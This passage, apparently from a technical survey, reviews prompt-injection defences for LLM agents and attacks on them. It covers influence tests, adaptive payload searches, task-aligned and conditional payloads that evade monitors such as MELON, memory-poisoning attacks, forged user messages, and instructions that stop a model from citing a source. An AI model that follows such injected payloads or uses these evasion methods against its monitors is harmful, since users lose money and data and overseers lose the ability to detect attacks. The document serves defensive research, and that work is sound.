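The result also depends on how thoroughly AttriGuard rewrites the untrusted text. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, the lightest setting, which only turns code-like structures into plain sentences, let through 12.2% of attacks. Adding the step that turns commands into third-person reports stopped every attack but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 76.5% to 70.6%.

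On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, AttriGuard lowered the average attack success rate on every model, but between 17% and 52% of attacks still succeeded. He and colleagues attribute the remaining successes mainly to the scoring, which counts any use of certain sensitive tools as a successful attack, even when the user's request calls for it.

### The adaptive test

For the adaptive test, He and colleagues drew 61 cases from AgentDojo and allowed the attacker 200 queries on each. They adapted the automated search by Nasr and colleagues, also giving the model that revised the payloads a description of the defence and a summary of its signals, including which calls it had blocked. AttriGuard used its most thorough rewriting.

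| Agent model | Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive, 200 queries | Adaptive, 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MELON | 0% | 82.0% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | PromptArmor | 0% | 29.5% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | PIGuard | 0% | 55.7% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | PromptArmor | 0% | 41.0% | Not tested |
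| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign (a version of Llama trained to resist injections) | 1.6% | 24.6% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AttriGuard | 0% | 9.8% | Not tested |

AttriGuard did far better than the other defences. MELON, which also tests influence, did worst, so testing influence is not enough by itself to resist an adaptive attacker. The sample is small. AttriGuard's rates correspond to four successful attacks on Gemini and six on Llama, and four out of 61 is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 16%.

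The larger budget helped the attacker against every other defence tested on Gemini, but not against AttriGuard. The attacks that got past AttriGuard needed a median of 6.5 queries on Gemini and 4.5 on Llama. The search seems to have either succeeded quickly or failed, as one would expect if success depended more on the attacker's goal than on the attack's wording.

Every successful attack that He and colleagues examined aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. The search had reduced the payload to little more than a hint that the site had further details. Agents opened the site to gather information for the user, and still did so after AttriGuard had rewritten the hint.

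The benchmark assigns the attacker's goals, so AttriGuard's single-digit rates partly reflect how many of the sampled goals fit a user's task. A real attacker with some idea of the task can choose a goal that fits. For example, someone who edits a supplier's web page can guess that an agent reading it is gathering information about the supplier.

### Was the attribution wrong?

He and colleagues argue that AttriGuard did not misattribute these actions, because the user's task could plausibly authorize the visit, so the payload did not need to exert extra control. They compare this to *delegation*, in which the user lets outside content decide something. If a user asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file, anyone who can edit the file can add an item, and the agent will follow the user's instructions by carrying it out. No causal test can fix this, because the user's request is the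 reason for the action.

In a case of partial delegation discussed by He and colleagues, a user asks an agent to read a web page and email Alice if the page is in English, or Bob if it is not. The page may decide between Alice and Bob, but it has no authority to add Carol. They count an attack that sends the email to Carol as one that AttriGuard should stop.

By that standard, the website in the successful attacks looks more like Carol than Bob, since the user never mentioned it. But most users would object to an agent emailing a stranger, not to it opening an extra page while researching something. So the argument about delegation is reasonable for a harmless visit, but it doesn't make the test's approval any safer, because the new page is another untrusted text that the attacker can use to deliver a further payload.

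The more a user leaves to outside content, the less control an attacker has to exert. He and colleagues accept that causal attribution cannot verify whether that content is genuine. Notes are an extreme case, because an employee who asks for a file on a supplier usually specifies the subject and leaves almost every fact to the agent's sources.

### Making the attacker's goal fit

Other researchers have deliberately built attacks around the user's task. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, classify an injection as *on-topic* if it is meant to cause an unauthorized change to the information or actions involved in the task. If a user wants a summary of an invoice, an injected advertisement is off-topic, but an instruction to report a lower total is on-topic. One of their real examples is an attack on agents connected to GitHub. The payload was in a public issue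 that looked like a normal bug report. While resolving the issue at a user's request, the agent copied information from private repositories into a public one.

Chang and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the attacks in 40 AgentDojo cases so that each was on-topic and changed only the content of an authorized action. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent model that resisted all 40 original attacks even without a defence.

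| Defence | Original attacks that succeeded | Rewritten attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under the rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 17.5% | Not given here |
| MELON | 0% | 20% | Not given here |
| Protect AI's classifier | 0% | 7.5% | 40% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 7.5% | 90% |
| CaMeL (separates planning from untrusted data) | 0% | 2.5% | 27.5% |

MELON gave no measurable protection, since 20% and 17.5% differ by only one case out of 40. The rewritten attacks also took effect only under a stated condition, which by itself is a problem for MELON, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of staying on topic.

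A payload that fits the user's task can be more persuasive as well as harder to detect. *Context manipulation attacks* tested this on the web agent Agent-E by inserting text into its plan.

*Context manipulation attacks* (2025) reports that, on tasks asking for opinions, text aligned with the user's task succeeded 94.7% of the time, compared with 70.7% for text that stated the attacker's goal directly. On factual tasks, the rates were 18.7% and 0%. *Mind the Web* (2025) describes similar payloads that imitate helpful suggestions or refinements of the task, and finds them especially effective when the user's request is open-ended. Neither result involved an influence test, but attacks evidently lose little effectiveness when they avoid commanding language.

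If the attacker's goal doesn't fit the user's task, the attacker can add steps that connect them. In an example from *AgentLAB* (2026), the user wants to add a calendar event and the attacker wants the agent to send an email. Going straight from one to the other would look odd, so the attacker adds a search of the user's email in between, which gives the agent a reason to send a message. Each step might then seem reasonable given the one before, and so pass a test that examines each action separately.

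The attacker can also change what the user appears to have authorized. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested an email assistant whose user had asked only for a summary. Another model wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a reply, and revised them after each failure. The attacking model succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with less than 1% for unoptimized emails. Its most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user, which the assistant treated as real permission. The best emails also worked, without further changes, on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

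AttriGuard might catch some of these forgeries, because its rewriting model is told to delete anything presented as a message to the assistant. It is harder to classify a passing remark to a colleague that the user has already approved the reply, and the model could keep that remark as a fact.

Plain wording also helps attackers against a defence that does not measure influence. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) altered a model's internal state to make it less likely to obey tool results, but blandly worded corrections to the contents of a legitimate tool call still succeeded on 13 of 18 samples.

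### Authorized actions that look like attacks

Making the test stricter, so that it also reacts when untrusted text supplies information, would make it more likely to flag authorized actions. In experiments by Ahad and colleagues on 24 matched cases, an authorized action such as the transfer to Alice looked more like an attack when a legitimate tool, rather than the user, supplied the account number.

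Each action's score, as in CausalArmor, is the support from the user's request minus the support from untrusted text. A lower score looks more like an attack. Moving the number from the user's request to the tool result lowered the score by an average of 1.18 when Llama 3.3 70B computed the probabilities and by 1.01 when Gemma 3 12B did. The score falls because deleting whichever text supplies the number, the request or the tool result, makes the number hard to predict. With Llama, support from the request fell by 0.43 and support from the tool result rose by 0.75, which together account for the full 1.18 drop.

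For comparison, Ahad and colleagues replaced the authorized action with an unauthorized one, such as a transfer to Mallory. This lowered the score by an average of only 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma. The harmless change had the larger effect in 23 of the 24 cases with Llama but in only 14 with Gemma, so the difference is much clearer in the averages than in individual cases.

These cases are artificial, and the experimenters supplied the actions instead of waiting for an agent to choose them. But the explanation doesn't depend on that, because any score that measures where a value came from will change when the value comes from somewhere else.

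### No threshold separates the two

Ahad and colleagues tried every threshold that could change their results, to see whether any would still catch the unauthorized actions while letting the authorized ones through. The table compares the result at CausalArmor's default threshold with the best result they could get without flagging any authorized action.

| Scoring model | Threshold | Authorized actions flagged | Unauthorized actions flagged |
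|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Default | 30 of 48 (62.5%) | 36 of 48 (75%) |
| Llama | No authorized action flagged | 0 of 48 | 12 of 48 (25%) |
| Gemma | Default | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 44 of 48 (91.7%) |
| Gemma | No authorized action flagged | 0 of 48 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) |

The test would interrupt most authorized actions at the default threshold and miss between 62% and 75% of unauthorized actions at the looser one. An attacker would not have to adapt to the looser test, because the unauthorized actions were not optimised to evade it.

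Adding a judge model sometimes helps. AgentWatcher, a monitor that applies written rules to the most influential passages, flagged 21 of 24 unauthorized actions and only 4 of 24 authorized ones when the external text agreed with the user. When the external text contradicted the user, it flagged all 48 actions, including those that correctly followed the user's request. In a separate test on 200 inputs, AgentWatcher reduced the attack success rate from 16% to zero, but the share of tasks completed fell from 60% to 28%.

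### How AttriGuard sorts its cases

AttriGuard has no numerical threshold. It automatically allows calls that exactly match the second run and leaves calls with different arguments to its judge model. Ahad and colleagues ran their matched cases through this procedure, with 240 checks on authorized calls and 240 on unauthorized ones.

| Outcome | Authorized calls | Unauthorized calls |
|---|---|---|
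| Allowed automatically | 70 | 138 |
| Sent to the judge model | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked by the judge model | 112 (66% of those sent) | 86 (85% of those sent) |
| Blocked in total | 113 (47% of all calls) | 87 (36% of all calls) |

The judge model was stricter with unauthorized calls, but it reviewed fewer of them because more than half matched the second run exactly and never reached it. AttriGuard therefore blocked a smaller share of unauthorized calls than of authorized ones, although the difference could be due to chance because the checks came from only 24 cases.

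Ahad and colleagues did not establish why the second run so often reproduced the unauthorized call. The rewriting may have removed the command from the attacker's text but kept the recipient's name, which the agent then used as information. The attacks that beat AttriGuard in its developers' adaptive test worked much the same way.

### What happened in complete runs

An agent can try something else after a call is blocked, so Ahad and colleagues ran agents from start to finish on 14 benchmark tasks, with and without AttriGuard. The external text was clean, agreed with the user or conflicted with the user. They repeated each combination five times, for 420 runs in total.

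| External text | Authorized result, no defence | Authorized result, AttriGuard | Unauthorized result, no defence | Unauthorized result, AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41 of 70 | 35 of 70 | 0 of 70 | 0 of 70 |
| Agrees with the user | 60 of 70 | 52 of 70 | 0 of 70 | 0 of 70 |
| Conflicts with the user | 38 of 70 | 47 of 70 | 17 of 70 | 2 of 70 |

AttriGuard reduced unauthorized results under conflict from 24.3% to 2.9%. Ahad and colleagues had predicted that it would also reduce authorized results more under conflict than when the text agreed, but the opposite happened. With clean or agreeing text, agents achieved the authorized result somewhat less often when AttriGuard was on. The test covered only 14 tasks and used a fixed conflicting instruction that was not adapted to the defence, so it provides little evidence about payloads that resemble the task.

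Under conflict, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorized proposals, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user wanted. It also wrongly blocked nine authorized proposals, and the user never got the authorized result in any of those runs.

The runs also exposed a fault in the version of AttriGuard that Ahad and colleagues tested. After a block, the agent's next set of tool calls sometimes ran without the usual check. Of 168 privileged calls, 18 ran unchecked, and two of those produced the attacker's result. Those two apparently account for both unauthorized results in the table, which would then be failures of the software, not of the causal test.

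### Strict tests, loose tests and the supplier's page

The supplier's account number shows why adjusting the test can't solve the problem. Suppose the vendor record has no number yet, and the agent takes it from the supplier's web page. An honest page and an altered page can be identical except for eight digits. Leave-one-out gives both pages about the same high score, so it flags the honest number along with the false one. AttriGuard keeps figures when it rewrites text, so it would probably clear both. A developer can choose between flagging the honest number and clearing the false one, but neither test has information that distinguishes the two pages.

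Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a general version of this. They consider two situations that the agent cannot tell apart even after verifying everything it can. The action is appropriate in one, and an attacker has made it look appropriate in the other. Any policy must take the action with the same probability p in both. It therefore wrongly refuses the legitimate action with probability 1 − p and carries out the attack with probability p, so reducing one error rate raises the other by the same amount.

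The proof also applies to an influence test that uses only what the agent can observe. It doesn't show that such pairs of situations always exist. A phone call to the supplier or an entry in the vendor record would distinguish the honest page from the altered one, which would remove the trade-off in that case. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect ambiguous cases to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

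Outside evidence on how often a strict test disturbs harmless selections is limited. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) ran AttriGuard's released code on agents that choose software packages, and it disturbed 6.9% of 348 natural selections. Blanket removal, a much cruder baseline, disturbed 11.5%. The paper describes AttriGuard's disturbance of these harmless cases as similar in size to its protection, but says the comparison should not be treated as a ranking because the defences enforce different rules.

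### Stating what the user authorized

Knowing where information came from does not establish permission to act on it. Several researchers conclude that a developer needs a separate record of what the agent may do. *APEX* (2026) argues that authorization has to be stated because nobody can infer it from the agent's execution. *ContextLure* (2026) recommends checking every tool call that has side effects against an independently maintained record of permissions, and asking the user to confirm high-impact actions.

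An experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggests that agents take fewer unauthorized actions when users state the limits. A colleague's message contained one request that the user had authorized and another that required an email to an outsider. Without an explicit rule about outside emails, GPT-5.4 sent the unauthorized email in 34% of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that such emails needed approval, both rates fell to zero. The rate for the older GPT-5.2 fell from 65% to 12%. These scenarios contained no payload, so an attacker who forged the approval might still succeed.

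Influence can still be part of such a check. *ARGUS* (2026) checks the kind of action the user authorized separately from the evidence that led the agent to choose a particular action. It allows outside text to supply the details of the task but not to redefine it. In one of its cases, a malicious transfer passes the first check because the user did ask for a payment, but fails the second.

For the supplier file, the developer could state that only the vendor record may determine an account number. An influence test on the account line would then have a definite rule to enforce, and it would reject the page's number however it was worded. The test would also reject a correct number from a legitimate page, and the employee would have to wait until someone added it to the record.

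## Payloads that act later or only under certain conditions

An influence test measures influence only in the contexts it tries. A payload that does nothing in those contexts scores close to zero, even if it has a large effect in others. An attacker can therefore write a payload that takes effect only under certain conditions, such as a particular request, a later date or the presence of a second document.

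A low score for such a payload is often correct. Suppose the supplier's web page contains text that affects an agent only when it handles refunds. That text changes nothing while the agent writes an ordinary supplier file, so "not influenced" is the right verdict for that file. The verdict is wrong if the payload acts in the agent's real run but has no effect in the test's re-runs. Even a correct verdict misleads a developer who takes it to mean that anything the agent later does with the page is safe.

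### How many re-runs a rare condition takes

Suppose a developer re-runs the agent on randomly altered contexts, and the payload's condition holds in each re-run with probability p. If the re-runs are independent, the chance that the condition holds at least once in n re-runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.02 and thirty re-runs, the chance of seeing the payload act at least once is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 0.45, so the developer is more likely than not to miss it completely. Raising the chance to 95% takes 149 re-runs, and the payload would act in only about three of them. The average effect over all 149 would still be very small.

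Probabilities this low are easy to reach when the payload depends on other text. If each re-run keeps each text independently with probability 0.4, and the payload works only alongside three particular texts, the payload and all three texts are present in about 2.6% of re-runs.

The formula also assumes that the re-runs vary the condition that triggers the payload. Thirty re-runs on the same afternoon all have the same date. If the payload acts only from next month, p is zero and no number of re-runs that afternoon will reveal it. The developer would have to change the date without knowing that the date is the trigger.

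| What the payload waits for | Example for the supplier's page | What the test would have to vary |
|---|---|---|
| A request | It acts only when someone asks about refunds | The user's request |
| A date or session | It acts only after the end of the quarter | The date, or the number of sessions |
| Other text | It acts only when an invoice is also in the context | The combination of texts |
| The absence of a test | It acts only when the employee's real task is present | The signs by which the payload can recognise a re-run |

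A condition doesn't protect a payload once the condition has been met. In AttnTrace's main prompt-injection experiment, the planted instruction specified a question and the wrong answer to give. Wang and colleagues traced answers to that question, so the condition held in every context they examined. A condition that requires other text to be present can make leave-one-out more informative. If the payload acts only when an invoice is also present, removing either one stops the effect, so both get high scores.

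### How conditional behaviour defeated MELON

MELON replaces the user's task in its second run and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool call in both runs. A payload that acts only when the real task is present produces no matching call in the second run.

Nasr and colleagues defeated MELON in this way on an agent running Llama 3.3 70B. Their automated search succeeded in 76% of cases even without information about the defence. By chance, it had found payloads that caused the malicious calls only in the run with the user's real task. They then gave the search MELON's paper and code. The model that revised the payloads soon added an explicit condition that the agent should act during ordinary work but not while summarising a file, which was MELON's replacement task. The success rate rose to 95%. Human testers produced another 69 successful attacks.

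Both automated attacks therefore defeated MELON because their payloads acted conditionally, but the attacker planned this only in the second. The 76% figure suggests that many effective payloads depend on the user's task even when the attacker doesn't plan it. A payload that presents the attacker's action as a step towards finishing that task has little effect when the task is missing.

More re-runs with the same replacement task would hardly have helped, because the payload would have stayed inert each time. A developer could make the re-run harder to recognise by choosing the replacement at random from a large set. But this presumably wouldn't expose a payload that acts only when the user's own task is present, since every replacement removes that task.

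A payload that stays inert in the re-run evades MELON, which flags actions that persist there. Leave-one-out and AttriGuard would detect a payload that stopped working in their altered contexts, because they flag actions that disappear when they remove or weaken the untrusted text.

AgentSentry's main alarm goes off only if the agent's real action depends on the suspicious words and a fixed probe, used in place of the user's request, also triggers the attacker's command. A payload written to stay inactive when the probe is present could therefore avoid this alarm. When Zhang and colleagues tried payloads designed to hide from the probe, three had no effect even on an undefended agent, because the disguise had weakened the command too much. AgentSentry stopped all the rest. This is encouraging, but the payloads came from a small prepared set, a much weaker test than the search that defeated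 MELON.

### Payloads that wait in memory

An agent's memory lets a payload outlast the context in which it arrived. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides such an attack into three stages. The agent must write something derived from the attacker's text into memory, retrieve it for a later request, and act on it. If these stages succeed with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7, each given success at the previous stage, the whole attack succeeds about 32% of the time. The memory doesn't have to repeat the attacker's wording, as long as it keeps the relevant meaning.

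AgentPoison, an early attack of this kind, plants a few malicious records in an agent's memory and optimises a trigger phrase so that the agent retrieves and follows those records when a request contains the phrase. *MemPoison* (2026) attacks agents that choose what to remember and rewrite it. It disguises the trigger as the name of a person or thing, because models tend to copy names exactly when they rewrite text.

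In MINJA, the attacker needs no direct access to the agent's memory and only sends queries that lead the agent to store the harmful records itself. This is a problem for tests that treat the user's request as trusted, because the attacker is a user. CausalArmor, for example, skips its test when the context contains no untrusted text, so it would presumably flag nothing while the agent was creating such a record.

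In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), outside content also made the commercial assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store false memories about the user, which they could retrieve after the content was gone. The same payloads worked across models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that one model stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of attempts. Once an assistant had retrieved the memory, it took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of tests. The success rate of the whole attack depended strongly on the model and on the software that managed its memory.

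To show that an effect travels through memory, an experiment has to remove the other routes. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) uses four sessions and wipes the conversation history between them so that the agent can't reread the malicious instruction there. The instruction enters in the first session, two harmless sessions follow, and the agent gets a chance to carry it out in the fourth. *MemoryDojo* (2026) similarly inserts a text into a single tool result and checks the agent's actions and responses in later sessions.

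*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes research that found four ways content can enter an agent's memory. The agent may save something on request, save it because of its standing instructions, condense a long session, or turn past experience into a reusable procedure. An influence test that runs only when the agent calls a "save" tool would probably miss some of these writes.

### Testing the note when the agent writes it

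A payload that travels through the agent's notes must first get its content into a note, and the untrusted page is still in the context when that note is written. The false account number on the supplier's page may do no harm until an invoice arrives, but deleting the page would already change the account line in the note. An influence test on the note could therefore flag the page months before the payment. This is an inference from how the scores work, and it holds only if no other text supplies the same number.

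A test at this stage can be run without knowing the condition that will later make the note harmful, but it doesn't show which influenced lines will turn out to be harmful.

Some records also reach memory without the model writing them. If the agent's software stores whole web pages for later retrieval, the model writes no note that could be tested. A payload in a stored page can stay inactive until a request brings the page into the context, as AgentPoison's planted records do.

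### Tracing the harm afterwards

Once the agent has done something harmful, an investigator no longer has to guess the condition that triggers the payload. Wang and colleagues tested AttnTrace on AgentPoison, using a healthcare agent that retrieved 50 records for each request, three of them malicious. They gave AttnTrace the agent's harmful action and had it select the five records most responsible.

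AttnTrace named five records, including all three malicious ones, so its precision was 60%, the highest possible for five records. Removing those five reduced the attack success rate from 93% to 3%. With triggers built by four other methods, AttnTrace found 94% to 100% of the malicious records, and removing the records it named reduced the success rate to between 2% and 7%.

AttnTrace did well here partly because the request contained the trigger, so the agent had retrieved the malicious records and there was a harmful action to trace. Without the trigger, those records would probably not have been in the context. The result is good evidence that AttnTrace can explain a harmful action, but not that it can find dormant records in advance. Tracing an action after it happens is also too late if the action is irreversible, as some payments are.

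### Testing a memory just before the agent uses it

DriftGuard works after the agent retrieves a memory but before it acts. The paper describes a flight-booking agent that has retrieved five memories. One looks suspicious but is harmless, while another looks routine but supplies a payment address that the attacker controls. Only neutralising the routine-looking memory prevents the theft of the user's credentials.

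To learn which memories are dangerous, *DriftGuard* uses counterfactual re-runs in advance. It restores the agent's state just before an action and has a language model rewrite one memory, removing suspected harmful directions while keeping benign facts. It then runs the original and the altered version to the end of the task, and records whether the rewriting

- changed the next action,
- stopped an attack,
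- stopped a violation of policy, or
- rescued a task that had failed.

DriftGuard repeats each comparison three times and takes the majority result. It uses these results to train a seven-billion-parameter model that predicts the same four outcomes from the request, the agent's history and the retrieved memories. Once deployed, the model scores each memory without re-runs.

The table shows results for an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna, with the threshold set so that each method flagged 10% of the harmless memories. The comparison method gave Claude Opus 5 a few examples and asked it to rank the memories.

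| Benchmark | Share of memories that changed the outcome | Found by DriftGuard | Found by Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 67% | 53% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 73% | 56% |
| MPBench (several kinds of memory attack) | 4.1% | 55% | 40% |

DriftGuard was clearly better, but harmful memories are rare. About four out of five memories it flagged would be harmless at the rates in the last row.

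The agent's history mattered for these predictions. On AgentPoison, removing it lowered DriftGuard's score for ranking harmful memories above harmless ones from 0.61 to 0.47, where 1 is perfect. One would expect this drop if a memory's danger depends on the situation in which the agent retrieves it.

Training in advance can still leave some conditions untested. If a memory's trigger never appeared in the training re-runs, DriftGuard would have labelled the memory harmless. The trained model might detect the danger when the trigger appears, but only by generalising from other attacks.

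### Influence absorbed into the agent's own text

Delay can also hide influence within a single session. The agent may read the supplier's page and reason about it for several steps before writing the note. By then, its reasoning may already contain the false account number.

Suppose the model writes the false account line with probability 0.95 when the context contains both the page and this reasoning, 0.93 when it contains only the reasoning, and 0.01 when it contains neither. Removing only the page lowers the probability by 0.02, while removing both the page and the reasoning lowers it by 0.94. Two independent sources that supply the same number could produce similar figures, but here the reasoning contains the number only because the agent read the page.

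Kim and colleagues describe a case in which such absorbed reasoning kept an attack going. A user asked an agent to read a landlord's notice and follow its instructions. The file also contained a second notice, falsely saying that the agent had to send a payment to unlock the full text. The agent accepted this claim in its reasoning. A cleaning step then removed the false notice from the file, but the agent still searched past transactions for the details it needed and sent the money.

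CausalArmor deals with this by replacing everything the agent wrote after the first flagged text with a placeholder, so the agent must plan again from the user's request and the cleaned text. In the landlord example, the agent went back to the real task and looked for the scheduled rent payment. Averaged over all models and attacks, 0.29% of attacks succeeded with this masking and 1.75% without it. Agents also completed slightly more ordinary tasks with masking (75.1% versus 74.6%).

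CausalArmor computes its influence scores while the agent's earlier reasoning is still in the context. It masks that reasoning only after it has flagged a text, so the masking protects the agent's second attempt but not the influence test. If the earlier reasoning already supports the attacker's action strongly enough, the page's score could fall below the threshold, and CausalArmor would not mask the reasoning. This is an inference from the published procedure, since the experiment did not measure how the earlier reasoning changes the scores.

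For a note, a developer could remove the page and all later reasoning before computing the score. But this would also remove legitimate work, such as comparing the page with the vendor record, so a large change in the note would not by itself indicate an attack. Kim and colleagues add that masking makes an agent's behaviour harder to debug.

AttriGuard, AgentSentry and DriftGuard all keep past actions fixed during replay, which could create a similar weakness. Suppose a payload has already led the agent to save the false account number in a draft. When the agent later copies the draft into its note, a re-run that weakens only the web page still includes the draft, so the agent will probably write the same number. The test would then clear the page that supplied the number. This too is an inference, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that AgentSentry doesn't remove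 attacker influence that remains outside the text it cleans.

### AgentSentry over longer runs

To catch an attack that develops slowly, AgentSentry compares its measurements over the last three tool returns. It uses M, the score for the action drawn out by the probe, and a second score, U. U is the share of re-runs that reproduce the agent's intended action with the user's request, minus the share that do so with the probe in its place. AgentSentry fits a straight line to the last three values of each score and computes

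risk = ½ × [max(0, −slope of U) + max(0, slope of M)]

The risk rises when the agent's actions depend less on the user's request or when the probe starts to find effective commands. AgentSentry raises an alarm when the risk reaches 0.25, provided that M was positive at least once. For example, if M is 0, 0 and then 1, its slope is ½, which is enough for an alarm even if U never falls.

In one case, this rule stopped an attack on the agent's free-text answer. A user was planning a trip to Paris and London, and the hotel reviews contained an instruction to recommend a particular hotel. Without a defence, the agent made the right tool calls and calculations but opened its answer with the attacker's recommendation. AgentSentry detected the attack at the first contaminated review. The agent was about to look up hotels in London and proposed the same action with the instruction removed, so the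 main alarm did not trigger. But M had just risen from zero, which triggered the trend rule, and AgentSentry cleaned the reviews. The final answer did not mention the attacker's hotel.

This success is little evidence that AgentSentry can measure influence on prose. The alarm came before the agent had written its answer, and it depended on the probe recognising a command. Here AgentSentry worked more like a detector, and a false statement without a command would probably not have set it off.

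Zhang and colleagues also built 96 longer attacks, in which the payload waited for a trigger, passed through memory or built up over several texts. Each spanned 3, 6, 12 or 24 pieces of outside content. Half tried to change the recipient of a message, while the other half kept the same recipient but made the agent collect and send more information than the user had asked for.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, out of 96 |
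|---|---|
| AgentSentry | 11 (11.5%) |
| MELON | 32 (33.3%) |
| CausalArmor | 37 (38.5%) |
| AttriGuard | 71 (74.0%) |

MELON withheld the messages users had asked for and so completed none of their tasks, which makes its result less useful than it looks. AttriGuard did far worse here than in the same group's tests with standard attacks, where at most 7.3% of attacks succeeded on average. AttriGuard examines each tool call separately, which may explain why it missed influence that had built up earlier. These comparisons come from AgentSentry's developers, who also designed the attacks.

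With the trend rule, 7 of the 48 attacks aimed at collecting excessive information succeeded, compared with 43 without it. The rule made almost no difference when the attacker changed the recipient, because that change was visible in the final tool call. A false line in a note is more like excessive collection, since the call that saves the note may look normal even though the note's content has changed.

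AgentSentry became less effective as the delay grew. Its rule for delayed actions stores a command for only three tool returns and applies only if the later action matches the earlier one exactly. A payload that acted after a longer delay, or led to a differently worded note, would presumably escape this rule.

AgentSentry protects better, but it also intervened in 9 of 96 matched tasks that contained no attack. In a separate measurement on ordinary tasks, it increased the average time from 17 to 38 seconds.

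Zhang and colleagues then prepared 36 attacks aimed at specific parts of AgentSentry. The attacks moved the trigger, split the payload across tool results, disguised it from the probe or presented a false recipient as a fact. Only 19 of them worked on an undefended agent, and AgentSentry stopped 17 of those. With so few cases, the true success rate of such attacks could be from about 1% to 33%. Both successful attacks presented the attacker's recipient as an ordinary fact, like a false account number on a supplier's page.

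They also tried six adaptive attacks through persistent memory, but none worked even without a defence. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well AgentSentry would resist a memory payload designed to evade it.

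## Attacks on the attribution model and the judge model

Most influence tests rely on a language model that reads the suspect text. AttriGuard uses one model to rewrite the untrusted text and another to judge doubtful tool calls. CausalArmor computes its scores on a surrogate model and uses another model to clean the content it flags. An attacker who can steer the agent with a piece of text may be able to steer one of these models too. The agent would then obey the payload without the test detecting it. Small text classifiers have the same weakness, but a general language model gives an attacker more ways to manipulate it because it follows instructions.

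### Asking the model for its sources

The way to trace an output with the least compute is to number the texts in the context and ask the model which of them support its answer. He et al. rejected this approach for AttriGuard because a model that has already followed an injection can generate a made-up justification for what it did.

In the TracLLM study, Wang and colleagues measured how easily an attacker can misdirect such citations. They planted malicious texts that led to a wrong answer, then asked GPT-4o to cite the texts behind that answer. In a second version, each planted text also included an instruction not to cite it. The table shows the share of cited texts that were planted. The TracLLM figures come from the first version only.

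| Data set | Planted content | GPT-4o's citations | GPT-4o's citations, told not to cite | TracLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | False facts | 88% | 50% | 89% |
| HotpotQA | False facts | 88% | 55% | 80% |
| MS-MARCO | False facts | 77% | 37% | 78% |
| MuSiQue | Instructions | 74% | 56% | 94% |
| NarrativeQA | Instructions | 63% | 44% | 96% |
| QMSum | Instructions | 83% | 57% | 98% |

GPT-4o traced false facts about as well as TracLLM, at a fraction of the cost, but adding a one-sentence instruction removed much of that accuracy. The attack was crude, and GPT-4o still cited many of the planted texts, so a payload optimised to evade tracing would probably reduce accuracy further.

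TracLLM should be much less sensitive to such a sentence, because a request not to be cited has little effect on the probability of a fixed answer.

The experiment covered answers to questions and meeting summaries, but the same problem could affect an agent's notes. A developer might tell the agent to write a source beside each line of the supplier file. The supplier's web page could contain an instruction to credit the account number to the vendor record. The email in the EchoLeak attack contained a similar instruction for Copilot not to mention the email. A false citation in a note may be worse than none, since an agent reading it in a later session would treat the number as coming from a trusted source.

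### Known-answer detection

Some detectors use a model's tendency to follow injected instructions to test for them. In *known-answer detection*, the developer chooses a random string, the secret key, and tells a detection model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, which is the text being tested. The detector classifies the text as clean if the reply contains the key. If the key is missing, the model has presumably followed an instruction in the text instead, so the detector classifies the text as contaminated.

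This detector resembles an influence test more than an ordinary detector does, because it records how a text affects a model. But it usually uses a different model from the agent's, and it tests whether that model can repeat a key instead of testing it on the agent's task.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, found that ordinary models do this job imperfectly. They lost the key on up to 10% of clean texts and kept it despite up to 21% of optimised injections. DataSentinel therefore fine-tunes the detection model to be easier to distract. Let ℓ be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model repeats the key. By default, training minimises

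average ℓ on clean texts − average ℓ on contaminated texts

so the model learns to keep the key when the text is clean and to lose it when the text contains an injection. Before each round of training, a simulated attacker works in the opposite direction. It searches for a string that, placed in front of the injected prompt, lets the detection model keep the key while the application's model still carries out the attacker's task. Three rounds took about three hours on one GPU.

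Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, using each as both the user's task and the attacker's. It missed at most 7% of the existing attacks and flagged at most 1% of clean texts. They then tried three adaptive attacks. Two used handwritten text that told the model to repeat a key if asked and otherwise follow the injected prompt. The third optimised the whole text with gradients for 50 steps, using random keys because the attacker didn't know the real one. DataSentinel missed at most 6% of these attacks, with one exception.

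The exception was sentiment analysis, which classifies a text as positive or negative. DataSentinel missed 87% of attacks when this was both the user's task and the attacker's. Liu and colleagues explain that such an attacker doesn't need to inject an instruction, because altering the data is enough to produce a wrong answer. The false account number on the supplier's page also works without an injected instruction. A model told to repeat a key should still do so after reading eight digits, so DataSentinel would presumably classify the page as clean.

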